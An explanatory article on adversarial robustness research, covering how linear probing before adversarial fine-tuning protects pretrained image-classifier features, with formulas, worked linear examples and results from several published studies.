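# Linear probing before adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained image classifiers

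## What is the two-stage recipe, and what is it compared with?

Linear probing before adversarial fine-tuning adapts a pretrained image classifier to a new task so that small, deliberate changes to an image do not easily change the classifier's answer. The first stage trains only the last layer and keeps the rest of the network fixed. The second stage trains the whole network, or a small module added to it, on images that an attack algorithm has altered. The usual alternative skips the first stage and trains every weight from the start.

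A classifier of this kind has two parts. The backbone, which holds nearly all the weights, turns an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector. The head, a single linear layer, turns the feature vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Pretraining fits the backbone to a large dataset, commonly ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A new task has its own classes, say 120 breeds of dog, so the old head is of no use and a new one with random weights takes its place. Write $B$ for the backbone's weights, $v$ for the head's weights (one column per class) and $g_B(x)$ for the feature vector of an image $x$. The network then computes

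$$f_{v,B}(x) = v^{\top} g_B(x).$$

Pretraining supplies a good starting value for $B$, here $B_0$. It supplies nothing for $v$.

Fine-tuning continues training on the new task's labelled images and updates both $v$ and $B$. Linear probing updates only $v$ and holds $B$ at $B_0$. Probing first and then fine-tuning is an older heuristic from non-adversarial training. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed it in detail in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022).

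### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the alteration. Most work on image classifiers measures that size by the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker under this limit can change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so budgets are usually written as fractions of 255. A budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to about 1.6% of the full range, and 8/255 by up to about 3.1%.

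*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example. If a network correctly assigns an image $x$ to class $c$, an altered image $z$ is an adversarial example when it lies within distance ε of $x$, is still a valid image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and gets its highest score from the network for a class other than $c$.

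The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on such images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem. With the weights split into head and backbone, it reads

$$\min_{v,\,B}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_{v,B}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

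In the formula, $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The perturbation $\delta$ is an array of the same shape as the image, and $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ keeps every entry of it within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that makes the loss largest. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over images and labels from the task's distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which the training set approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training, a search for weights that keep the average low.

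For a deep network the inner maximum is usually out of reach of exact computation, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting at the original image or at a random point near it, PGD repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_{v,B}(x^{t}), y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of that slope, so every pixel value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value outside the budget back within it. The number in a name such as PGD-7 is the number of steps. A common training setting is PGD-7 with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, which can move a pixel value from its original level to the edge of the budget in four steps, leaving three for corrections. Adversarial training runs this attack on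 every batch of images, using the network's current weights, and then updates those weights on the perturbed images.

The same procedure can be used in pretraining. A backbone pretrained this way is called robust, and one pretrained only on unperturbed images is called standard. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all pretrained models in public repositories are standard because robust pretraining is expensive.

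### The recipe, step for step

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives the following algorithm for the adversarial version of linear probing before fine-tuning.

1. Attach a head with random weights to the pretrained backbone. Freeze the backbone at $B_0$ and train the head alone on the new task, on clean images or on adversarial ones. In the adversarial case the objective is the min-max formula above with the outer minimum taken over $v$ only. The attack still works through the whole network, frozen part included.
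2. Keep the trained head and unfreeze the backbone. Train all the weights on adversarial images, usually at a lower learning rate (the size of each weight update) than a random head would call for.

End-to-end adversarial fine-tuning is step 2 without step 1.

| | Two-stage recipe | End-to-end adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone at the outset | pretrained, $B_0$ | pretrained, $B_0$ |
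| Before the backbone moves | train the head alone | nothing |
| Head when the backbone starts to move | already fitted to the task | random |
| Objective from then on | min-max over $v$ and $B$ | min-max over $v$ and $B$ |
| Base learning rate for all weights in Hua and colleagues | 0.0001 (0.00005 on Stanford Dogs) | 0.0005 |

Both procedures minimise the same function from the same backbone, and the intended difference between them is the head they start with. The learning rate also differs. Hua and colleagues chose it for each method by performance on held-out validation images, and they extended the search to values about ten times lower for the runs with a probed head. Comparing each method at its own best learning rate is the fair test for a practitioner, but it does not separate the effect of the head from the effect of the smaller updates that a good head permits.

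The second stage can also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes most or all of the backbone's weights and trains a small number of parameters along with the head. Hua and colleagues applied the recipe to full fine-tuning and to three parameter-efficient methods: Adapter, which inserts a small extra block into each layer; LoRA, which adds a trainable low-rank correction to some of the weight matrices; and Bias, which updates only the network's additive constants. They set the new modules in Adapter and LoRA to zero so that the network starts stage two computing exactly what it did after probing. They left out visual prompt tuning, which feeds extra trainable vectors into each attention layer, because even vectors of zeros change the layer's output. The parameter-efficient methods do not always use a lower learning rate after probing. For Adapter on CIFAR-100, the base rate ended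 up ten times higher after probing than from a random head.

Three names for the starting head recur in this literature. Random linear initialization (RanLI) gives the head random weights, as in end-to-end training. Standard linear initialization (StdLI) uses a head trained by linear probing on clean images, and robust linear initialization (RoLI) uses one trained by linear probing on adversarial images. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) also uses both kinds of probing, under the names standard and adversarial linear finetuning.

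### Two kinds of backbone, two kinds of probe

"Robust" in "robust linear initialization" refers to how the head was trained. The backbone can be standard or robust with either kind of probe, so there are four combinations, and the main experiments are spread very unevenly across them.

| | Head probed on clean images | Head probed on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backbone | Kumar and colleagues, but with ordinary fine-tuning afterwards | Hua and colleagues, but as a probe with no second stage |
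| Robust backbone | Hua and colleagues, in comparisons on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 and a speed test on Stanford Dogs | Hua and colleagues, in their main experiments on five datasets |

Neither entry in the top row is the full recipe. Kumar and colleagues ran both stages from standard backbones but did not use attacks in training. Hua and colleagues trained heads adversarially on standard backbones and measured the results, but did not fine-tune from those heads. Hua and colleagues' gains from probing all come from the bottom row, mostly from its right-hand cell.

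Ngnawé and colleagues are not in the table because they never use linear probing. They fine-tune end to end from a randomly initialized head, mostly on standard backbones, and call this robust fine-tuning. Their work is the most detailed account of the baseline that a two-stage recipe would have to beat in the top row, but it cannot show whether the recipe does so.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

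Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack has altered each image. PGD accuracy is robust accuracy under PGD. Hua and colleagues test with ten PGD steps but train with seven.

An adversarial example may exist for an image even if an attack fails to find it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound too high. Croce and Hein traced PGD's failures to two causes. The first is its fixed step size, which suits some networks but not others. The second is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a network is extremely confident in the right class. PGD then has almost no gradient to guide its search, even though the network may be easy to fool. Multiplying all of a network's scores by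 a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its predictions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the scores. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, but looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, with 5,000 queries per image. An image counts towards AutoAttack accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 published defences, nearly all scored below the robust accuracy reported in their papers, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

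The budget ε matters as much as the attack. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and a larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, plus others. Without ε, "50% robust accuracy" could describe a strong defence or a weak one. Carlini and colleagues argue that a robustness claim needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do, because no experiment could properly contradict the claim without one. The attacker in PGD and in three of AutoAttack's four components has full access to the network's weights.

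Budgets can differ between columns of results, even within a single paper. Hua and colleagues report PGD-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255 on all five of their datasets, but their main AutoAttack figures use 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on the other three. On Stanford Dogs, a network's AutoAttack accuracy can therefore be well above its PGD accuracy, although AutoAttack is the harder test, because it is run at half the budget. The robust backbones in these experiments were also pretrained with PGD-3 at 4/255, while fine-tuning used 8/255. Ngnawé and colleagues train and test at the same budget, either 4/255 or 8/255, and mostly measure robustness with ten steps of the self-adjusting PGD.

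### The datasets

Seven labelled image collections recur.

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, which John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, give as 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same image size and the same split, with 100 classes.
- Caltech-256 covers a wide variety of everyday objects in 257 classes.
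- CUB-200 (in full, CUB-200-2011) asks for the species of a bird, out of 200.
- Stanford Dogs asks for a dog's breed, out of 120.
- Stanford Cars asks for the model of a car, out of 196.
- FGVC-Aircraft asks for the variant of an aircraft, out of 100.

Hua and colleagues use the first five, and Ngnawé and colleagues the last five, so both groups use Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs. These datasets are small compared with those used for pretraining. For example, the Caltech-256 split that both groups use has 57 training images per class. The CIFAR images are also much smaller than the inputs that the backbones expect. Hua and colleagues enlarge them inside the network, after the attacker has perturbed them, so on CIFAR the budget ε applies to the pixels of the original 32-by-32 image.

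## Why would training the head first protect the pretrained features?

Fine-tuning can damage a backbone that already suits the new task, and a random head is a likely cause. A random head makes large errors, and gradient descent reduces them by changing the head and the backbone at the same time. The backbone therefore adjusts to a head that is still changing. A head trained beforehand makes smaller errors, so gradient descent needs to change the backbone less. Kumar and colleagues proved a version of this argument for linear networks and then tested it on deep ones. Their work and the theory that followed it cover ordinary fine-tuning on clean inputs, not fine-tuning with an adversarial loss.

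### The gradient in a small example

A network with two inputs and two features is small enough to check by hand. Let the backbone be a 2-by-2 matrix $B$ and the head a pair of numbers $v$, so that the output is $f(x) = v \cdot Bx$. With the loss $\tfrac12 (f-y)^2$, the gradient on the backbone is

$$\nabla_B L = (f - y)\, v\, x^{\top},$$

which is the error times the head times the input.

Suppose pretraining has produced $B$ = the identity matrix, so that each feature simply equals one of the inputs. The new task supplies one training example, $x = (1, 0.1)$ with label $y = 1$. A random head $v = (0, 0.5)$ gives $f = 0.05$, an error of −0.95 and the gradient

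$$\nabla_B L = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -0.475 & -0.0475 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Gradient descent subtracts this matrix. After one step of size 1, the second feature changes from the second input alone to 0.475 times the first input plus 1.0475 times the second. The head gave all its weight to the second feature, so the fastest way to reduce the loss by changing the backbone was to mix the first input into that feature, even though nothing was wrong with it.

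When fine-tuning starts from the probed head $v = (1, 0)$, the output is exactly 1, so the error and gradient are zero and the backbone does not change. With an adversarial loss, the gradient is no longer exactly zero, because an attacker who shifts $x$ brings the error back. Any other head with $v_1 + 0.1v_2 = 1$ also fits the example. Gradient descent on the head alone, starting from $(0, 0.5)$, would end near $(0.94, 0.59)$. A useful probe needs enough data to determine both head weights, which a single example cannot do.

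The same step leaves the features of some inputs unchanged. The input $u = (-0.1, 1)$ is at right angles to $x$, so its feature vector stays at $(-0.1, 1)$, while the feature vector of $x$ moves from $(1, 0.1)$ to about $(1, 0.58)$. The network now has to use one head for both the updated features of inputs like $x$ and the old features of inputs like $u$. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

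### The theorem for linear networks

Kumar and colleagues analysed the same kind of network at full size, with $d$ inputs, $k$ features and squared loss. They made these assumptions:

- An ideal backbone $B_\star$ and an ideal head $v_\star$ generate the labels exactly.
- The pretrained backbone $B_0$ lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$, apart from a rotation of the features. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.)
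- The training inputs span only an $m$-dimensional subspace $S$, with $m < d - k$. Their illustrative sizes are 10,000 inputs, 100 features and 5,000 spanned dimensions.
- The out-of-distribution test inputs vary in every direction, including those outside $S$.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps.

As in the small example, each term of the backbone's gradient is a product whose last factor is a training input, so fine-tuning never changes the features of an input perpendicular to all the training data. Fine-tuning can get such inputs right only if the head comes close to $v_\star$, the head that suits the original features.

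The head cannot change that much without a large change in the backbone, because the matrix $vv^{\top} - BB^{\top}$ stays constant under gradient flow. The change in the backbone affects only inputs with a component in $S$, and $v_\star$ is then the wrong head for those inputs. Fine-tuning from a bad head must therefore cause errors either inside the training span or outside it.

The resulting lower bound on the out-of-distribution error is

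$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^{\perp})}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|_2)}{(1+\|w_\star\|_2)^2} - \epsilon\right),$$

where $w_\star = B_\star^{\top} v_\star$ holds the ideal network's overall weights on the inputs. The factor $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The cosine is above zero when every direction that the pretrained features use lies at least partly outside the training span. The quantity $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^{\top}v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^{\top}v_\star)^2|$ measures how badly the starting head $v_0$ is aligned with the ideal one. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early does not avoid it.

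An example with two input coordinates and one feature illustrates the size of the damage. The ideal and pretrained backbones are both $(0.6, 0.8)$, the ideal head is 1, and all the training inputs lie along the first axis. Linear probing finds a head of 1, which gives the two coordinates their correct weights, 0.6 and 0.8. Fine-tuning from a head of 0 ends with a head of about 0.67 and a backbone of about $(0.90, 0.8)$. The weight on the first coordinate is again 0.6, so the model fits the training data perfectly, but the weight on the second is 0.53 instead of 0.8.

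A better starting head reduces $\varphi$ and therefore the lower bound on the error, but the error itself can still be high. Kumar and colleagues proved the error small only in the case of perfect pretrained features. In that case, if the training data determine the head, probing recovers the ideal head, both gradients are zero, and fine-tuning does not change the network. But probing alone already solves such a task, and they describe the result as a first cut. For imperfect features, they proved no upper bound on the error of probing followed by fine-tuning. They did prove that fine-tuning beats probing in distribution with such features, because no head on the frozen features can fit the training data exactly, and this is the reason for adding the second stage.

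Later work has reused the linear argument without extending it much. *FACT* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning with a small selected set of samples and acknowledges that the linear analysis is a simplification.

The theorem concerns inputs outside the span of the training data, which usually come from a different distribution. But with a very small training set, even test images from the same distribution can fall partly outside the span. Kumar and colleagues connect this to Kornblith and colleagues' earlier finding that probing could beat fine-tuning when there were very few training examples. Fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets in that study once there were more than about 30 examples per class. The Caltech-256 split with 57 training images per class is above that threshold, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a large gain in clean accuracy there.

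### Ten distribution shifts

To test the prediction, Kumar and colleagues trained on one dataset and measured accuracy on both held-out images from the same source and images of a different kind with the same classes. For DomainNet, they trained on sketches of 40 classes and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of them. For FMoW, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on ones of Africa and Europe. They also trained on CIFAR-10 for two shifts and on ImageNet for four. All the backbones were standard, mostly ResNet-50 networks pretrained without class labels.

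| Average accuracy (%) | In-distribution, 6 datasets | Out-of-distribution, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Probing first raised average accuracy by almost ten points on shifted data and about half a point on unshifted data, but the effect varied widely by dataset. On DomainNet, accuracy on the shifted images rose from 55.5% to 80.7%, about a quarter of the summed gain across the ten datasets. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set built to resemble CIFAR-10 closely, it rose from 92.3% to 93.5%. On the unshifted FMoW images, probing first lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 51.8%, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that poor pretrained features may be the reason.

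Probing alone scored seven points above fine-tuning on shifted data, so the frozen backbone accounts for much of the gain. Fine-tuning after probing added 2.7 points on average. But with two backbones from CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, it lowered accuracy on Living-17, a dataset of 17 animal categories whose shifted test set contains different subtypes of each animal. Accuracy on the shifted images fell from 78.6% to 77.0% with one backbone and from 87.6% to 86.1% with the other.

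Kumar and colleagues also checked the theorem's conditions one at a time. When they used shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning improved to an average of 61.3%, still below probing's 67.1%. When they used a weaker pretrained backbone on Living-17, fine-tuning beat probing on shifted images by 71% to 66%. Fine-tuning also beat probing on CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small. The advantage of frozen features depends on good features and a large shift, as the theory predicts.

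Kokate, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice*, report a related pattern in models of electrical brain recordings. Models that performed well with a frozen backbone sometimes lost that advantage under full fine-tuning, which they call consistent with feature distortion on small datasets. An unsuitable learning rate could also explain the loss, because they used one learning rate for all models in each training regime. They did not try probing followed by fine-tuning.

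### Measuring how far the features move

Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the features, because higher accuracy does not show that the backbone moved less. They calculated the Euclidean distance between each image's feature vectors before and after fine-tuning, then averaged over images. On CIFAR-10 the average distance was 0.0223 when fine-tuning started from a random head and 0.0007 when it started from a probed one. On FMoW the figures were 0.0487 and 0.0057, and on DomainNet 2.08 and 0.0019. In nine of ten comparisons the features of in-distribution images moved further than those of shifted images, an unevenness that the theory calls distortion.

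The measurements fit the theory but do not separate the head's effect from that of the learning rate. Kumar and colleagues found that the best learning rate after probing tends to be lower, which also reduces feature changes by making updates smaller. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) offers a partly controlled comparison. In federated learning, many clients fine-tune copies of a shared model on their own data. Probing first again gave smaller Euclidean changes in the features on the DomainNet and Digit5 image collections. It also gave better accuracy across all clients' data at the same loss on each client's own data, so a difference in local fit cannot explain the gain.

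Euclidean distance can also overstate how much fine-tuning changes the features. If fine-tuning doubles every feature vector, the distance is large, but halving the head's weights restores the original predictions. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore also tracked the cosine between old and new feature vectors, their dot product, and the length of the new vector. With longer probing, the distance fell steadily, but the length and the dot product first rose and then fell. After moderate probing, fine-tuning mostly stretched the features along their old directions, which can separate the classes better without rearranging the features much.

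Ren and colleagues also tested more directly whether useful structure survives. They fine-tuned a small digit-recognition network after seven lengths of probing, then paired every resulting head with every resulting backbone, for 49 combinations. Heads from other runs worked badly on backbones fine-tuned after little or no probing but much better on those fine-tuned after longer probing, so the backbones with longer probing must have kept similar features.

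### From the linear model to deep networks

In a deep network the features are not linear in the inputs, but a similar formula holds approximately at the start of fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, derived it with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a tool that treats the network's output as linear in small changes to its weights. In the notation used for the classifier so far, the features of an image $x$ change by

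$$g_B(x) - g_{B_0}(x) \;\approx\; \eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\, v_0\, (e_{y_i} - p_i).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $v_0$ is the starting head. The vector $e_{y_i}$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and $p_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, so their difference is the error on training image $x_i$. The kernel $K(x, x_i)$ measures how strongly an update made for $x_i$ also changes the features of $x$. In the linear network, $K$ is zero when $x$ and $x_i$ are perpendicular, and Tomihari and Sato use the formula to recover Kumar and colleagues' result about unchanged features.

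Probing reduces the error term, as the small example suggests. Tomihari and Sato found that it also increases the size of the head's weights. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, so training tends to enlarge these weights. The effect is strongest in probing because only the head can change. On CB, a small text-classification dataset, the Frobenius norm (overall size) of the head's weight matrix rose from 0.95 to 24.8 during probing, while fine-tuning from a random head left it at 0.96.

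A larger head reduces how far the features must move to produce a given change in the class scores, even though $v_0$ multiplies the feature change at each step. This is because the head enters the backbone's effect on the scores twice, once in the update to the features and once in turning features into scores. With a head ten times larger, one step moves the features ten times as far and the scores a hundred times as far, so the same change in the scores requires only a tenth as much feature movement. Tomihari and Sato checked this by rescaling the head just before fine-tuning, and larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, with or without probing first.

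The same calculation splits each early change in the scores into a part due to the head's update and a part due to the backbone's. On CB, the backbone's part was about 0.20 times the size of the total change with a random head and about 1.00 times after probing. After probing, the second stage therefore still works mainly through the backbone, where small movements have a large effect.

The large head worsens calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. On another text dataset, RTE, the worst-case calibration error was 64% after probing and fine-tuning and 53% after fine-tuning alone. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant fitted on validation data, reduced these errors to 14% and 26%, respectively, without changing any predicted class. Croce and Hein found that large scores can also make the cross-entropy gradients used by PGD vanishingly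 small.

The kernel formula also covers LoRA, one of the parameter-efficient methods in Hua and colleagues' adversarial experiments. Tomihari and Sato showed that, in the linear model, LoRA behaves much like full fine-tuning, except that a constant scales the backbone's contribution. On RTE, probing before LoRA reduced the average feature change from 10.6 to 4.6. Their theory covers a single pass over the data in the kernel regime. Their experiments used one language model, RoBERTa-base, on 13 text datasets and did not include image classifiers.

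Theory for the baseline is also recent. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) gives guarantees for sufficiently wide networks that combine a pretrained backbone with a random head, a case that earlier results did not directly cover.

### How long should the head train?

Ren and colleagues argue that training the head to convergence isn't always best, even if smaller errors protect the backbone. They call the average size of the error term, $\|e_{y_i} - p_i\|$, the energy available at the start of fine-tuning, and show that the average feature change is at most a constant times this energy. The bound is loose and rests on approximations, but it shows a trade-off between protecting the features and letting them adapt. If the head already fits every training image, the features can barely change, which is desirable only when they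 are already right for the task.

They compared no probing, 200 epochs of probing, and a probing length chosen on validation data. The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning for two of their tasks, Flowers (flower species) and CIFAR-100. MoCo is a pretraining method that uses no class labels.

| Pretraining and new task | No probing | 200 epochs | Chosen length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo on ImageNet, to Flowers | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
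| Supervised on ImageNet, to Flowers | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| Supervised on CIFAR-10, to Flowers | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
| MoCo on ImageNet, to CIFAR-100 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| Supervised on ImageNet, to CIFAR-100 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| Supervised on CIFAR-10, to CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 66.0 |

Probing for 200 epochs did worse than no probing in six of their ten settings, which include a third image dataset, STL-10, and a task on molecules. The chosen length did best of the three in all ten. Part of that advantage comes from having an extra hyperparameter to tune, and several margins are a few tenths of a point. For the supervised ImageNet backbone, the most ordinary kind, probing for the chosen length added between 0.2 and 1.0 points over no probing. These are in-distribution accuracies, where Kumar and colleagues also found only a small average gain.

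The energy account does not fit every row equally well. On Flowers with the CIFAR-10 backbone, the head reached only 7% training accuracy after 200 epochs, so plenty of error remained to update the backbone. Accuracy after fine-tuning was still almost 17 points lower than without probing, and too little energy can hardly be the reason. The size or direction of the head's weights may matter in this case, but Ren and colleagues did not separate the possibilities.

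They suggest trying several lengths of probing and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy after fine-tuning. The head's training accuracy is a poor guide because the best stopping point usually comes before it levels off. Where the head fits the training images very quickly, they suggest label smoothing during probing, which replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower value. The head then converges to predictions that still differ from the true labels, so some error remains when fine-tuning starts. On STL-10 with a supervised ImageNet backbone, label smoothing raised validation accuracy from 97.6% to 97.9%.

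In practice, a linear head often leaves substantial error. A head trained on the supervised ImageNet backbone reached only 63% training accuracy on CIFAR-100. The zero gradient in the small example is a limiting case, and Ren and colleagues criticise Kumar and colleagues' theory for relying on it.

### When the backbone lacks a feature

What happens to the remaining error depends on its cause. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied a task that needs one feature the pretrained network lacks. Their network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Pretraining has found $m$ of the $m+1$ units that generate the labels, and fine-tuning must find the last.

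Probing cannot supply the missing unit, so it compensates by changing the head's weights on the known units. The probed head is then the best one for the incomplete backbone, but its weights would be wrong if the backbone had the missing unit. Boursier and Flammarion give this as the reason probing followed by fine-tuning does not reach zero test error in their setting, and they confirm the failure in a small simulation. The result does not contradict the proof by Kumar and colleagues, who assume that the backbone already has every feature the task needs.

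Their alternative keeps re-fitting the head while the backbone changes. In the idealised version, the head learns infinitely faster than the hidden layer, so it is always optimal for the current features. They also start the unused unit with very small weights, so its direction changes much faster than the pretrained units' directions. In the limit, the pretrained units stay fixed while the unused unit learns the missing feature, and the number of examples needed grows only linearly with the input dimension. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and ideal features at right angles to one another.

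Giving the head a higher learning rate throughout fine-tuning is a rough practical alternative to training it first. Kumar and colleagues tried a rate ten times higher on Living-17. Accuracy on shifted images rose from 77.7% to 80.4%, but a separate probing stage protected the features better, at least on this dataset, with accuracy reaching 82.6%.

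## Does the protection survive an adversarial loss?

On clean data, probing protects the backbone because a head that fits the training images leaves little error to drive the backbone's updates. Adversarial perturbations bring back some of that error at every step, in an amount that depends on both the backbone and the head. If small pixel changes shift the pretrained features a lot, the loss is large at the start of adversarial fine-tuning, even when the head has no error on clean images.

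### The worst-case error in a linear model

In the linear network $f(x) = v \cdot Bx$, the best attack has an exact formula. The list $B^{\top}v$ holds the overall weight of each input, so shifting input $j$ by $\delta_j$ shifts the output by $\delta_j$ times the $j$-th weight. An attacker who may shift each input by at most ε does the most harm by shifting all of them by the full ε, each in the direction that pushes the output further from the label. The effects add up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values:

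$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} |f(x+\delta) - y| \;=\; |f(x) - y| + \varepsilon\,\|B^{\top}v\|_1.$$

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a general version that covers other ways of measuring the perturbation. The first term on the right is the clean error, and the factor $\|B^{\top}v\|_1$ is the network's input sensitivity. Probing on clean data reduces the clean error but does not take the input sensitivity into account.

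The two-feature network from the earlier feature distortion example shows the consequence. Its training example is $x = (1, 0.1)$ with label 1, and the attacker now has a budget of ε = 0.3. In the original backbone, each feature equals one input. In a more fragile backbone, the first feature is $0.78x_1 + 2.22x_2$, which also equals 1 on the training example, so the head $(1, 0)$ fits perfectly with either backbone.

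| Backbone and head | Clean error | Input sensitivity | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either backbone, random head (0, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Original backbone, probed head (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Fragile backbone, probed head (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0.90 |

Probing removes almost three quarters of the worst-case error with the original backbone but less than a fifth with the fragile one. A budget of 0.3 is far larger than the usual 4/255, but this network has only two inputs. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has about 150,000 inputs, where many tiny weights can add up to a large sensitivity.

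If the original backbone represents a robust one and the fragile backbone a standard one, probing should reduce the early gradients much more on a robust backbone than on a standard one. This is only an illustration, because the sensitivities of 1 and 3 are made up, and real classifiers are nonlinear and train with cross-entropy. The difference is still plausible because adversarial pretraining, unlike standard pretraining, penalises sensitivity.

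The backbone's gradient depends on the size of the head's weights as well as on the error, and the probed head's weights are twice as large as the random head's. With the fragile backbone, the gradient's overall size is 0.56 with the random head and either 0.66 or 1.22 after probing, depending on which way the attacker pushes the output. Probing therefore makes the first step on a single example larger. With the original backbone, the two sizes after probing are 0.21 and 0.39.

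Averaging over the two attack directions leaves a gradient of 0.38 for the fragile backbone and 0.09 for the original one. The 0.38 gradient lowers the first feature's dependence on both inputs by the same amount. Adversarial training is supposed to make features less sensitive, so a large gradient on a fragile backbone doesn't necessarily mean the head is bad. Preventing all change in the features would also preserve their fragility.

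A network can also resist the attack by ignoring its input. If it always outputs 0, its sensitivity is zero and its error on the example is 1 for any budget ε. When ε exceeds one third, the fragile backbone has an error above 1, even with a head that fits the clean data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that in linear regression, the all-zero solution becomes optimal once the budget passes a threshold that depends on the data.

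They also prove a more encouraging result for models with more inputs than training examples. Up to a certain perturbation budget ε, the weights that minimize the adversarial loss still fit every clean training example exactly, and are the least sensitive weights that do. But this result assumes that training can choose all the input weights freely. A probe can only recombine frozen features, and those combinations may not include the least sensitive solution.

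Some evidence suggests that heads on frozen standard features are a poor starting point for robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard vision transformer to five datasets with seven methods, all on clean images, and measured its robustness throughout training with PGD attacks at ε = 1/255. They scored each method by the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. Linear probing scored lowest on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs. Low clean accuracy also lowers the score, so it reflects more than sensitivity to attacks.

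### Delayed learning from standard backbones

End-to-end adversarial fine-tuning of a standard backbone can greatly reduce clean accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned two standard vision transformers, ViT and Swin, on five datasets at budgets from 1/255 to 9/255, and compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary fine-tuning. Even at 1/255, clean accuracy fell by up to 14 points. At 4/255 it fell by at least 10 points on every dataset, and in the worst cases the final accuracy was below 5%. The loss was greatest on tasks with very similar classes. At 4/255, Swin reached 80.0% clean accuracy on the varied objects of Caltech-256 but 7.7% on the aircraft variants of FGVC-Aircraft.

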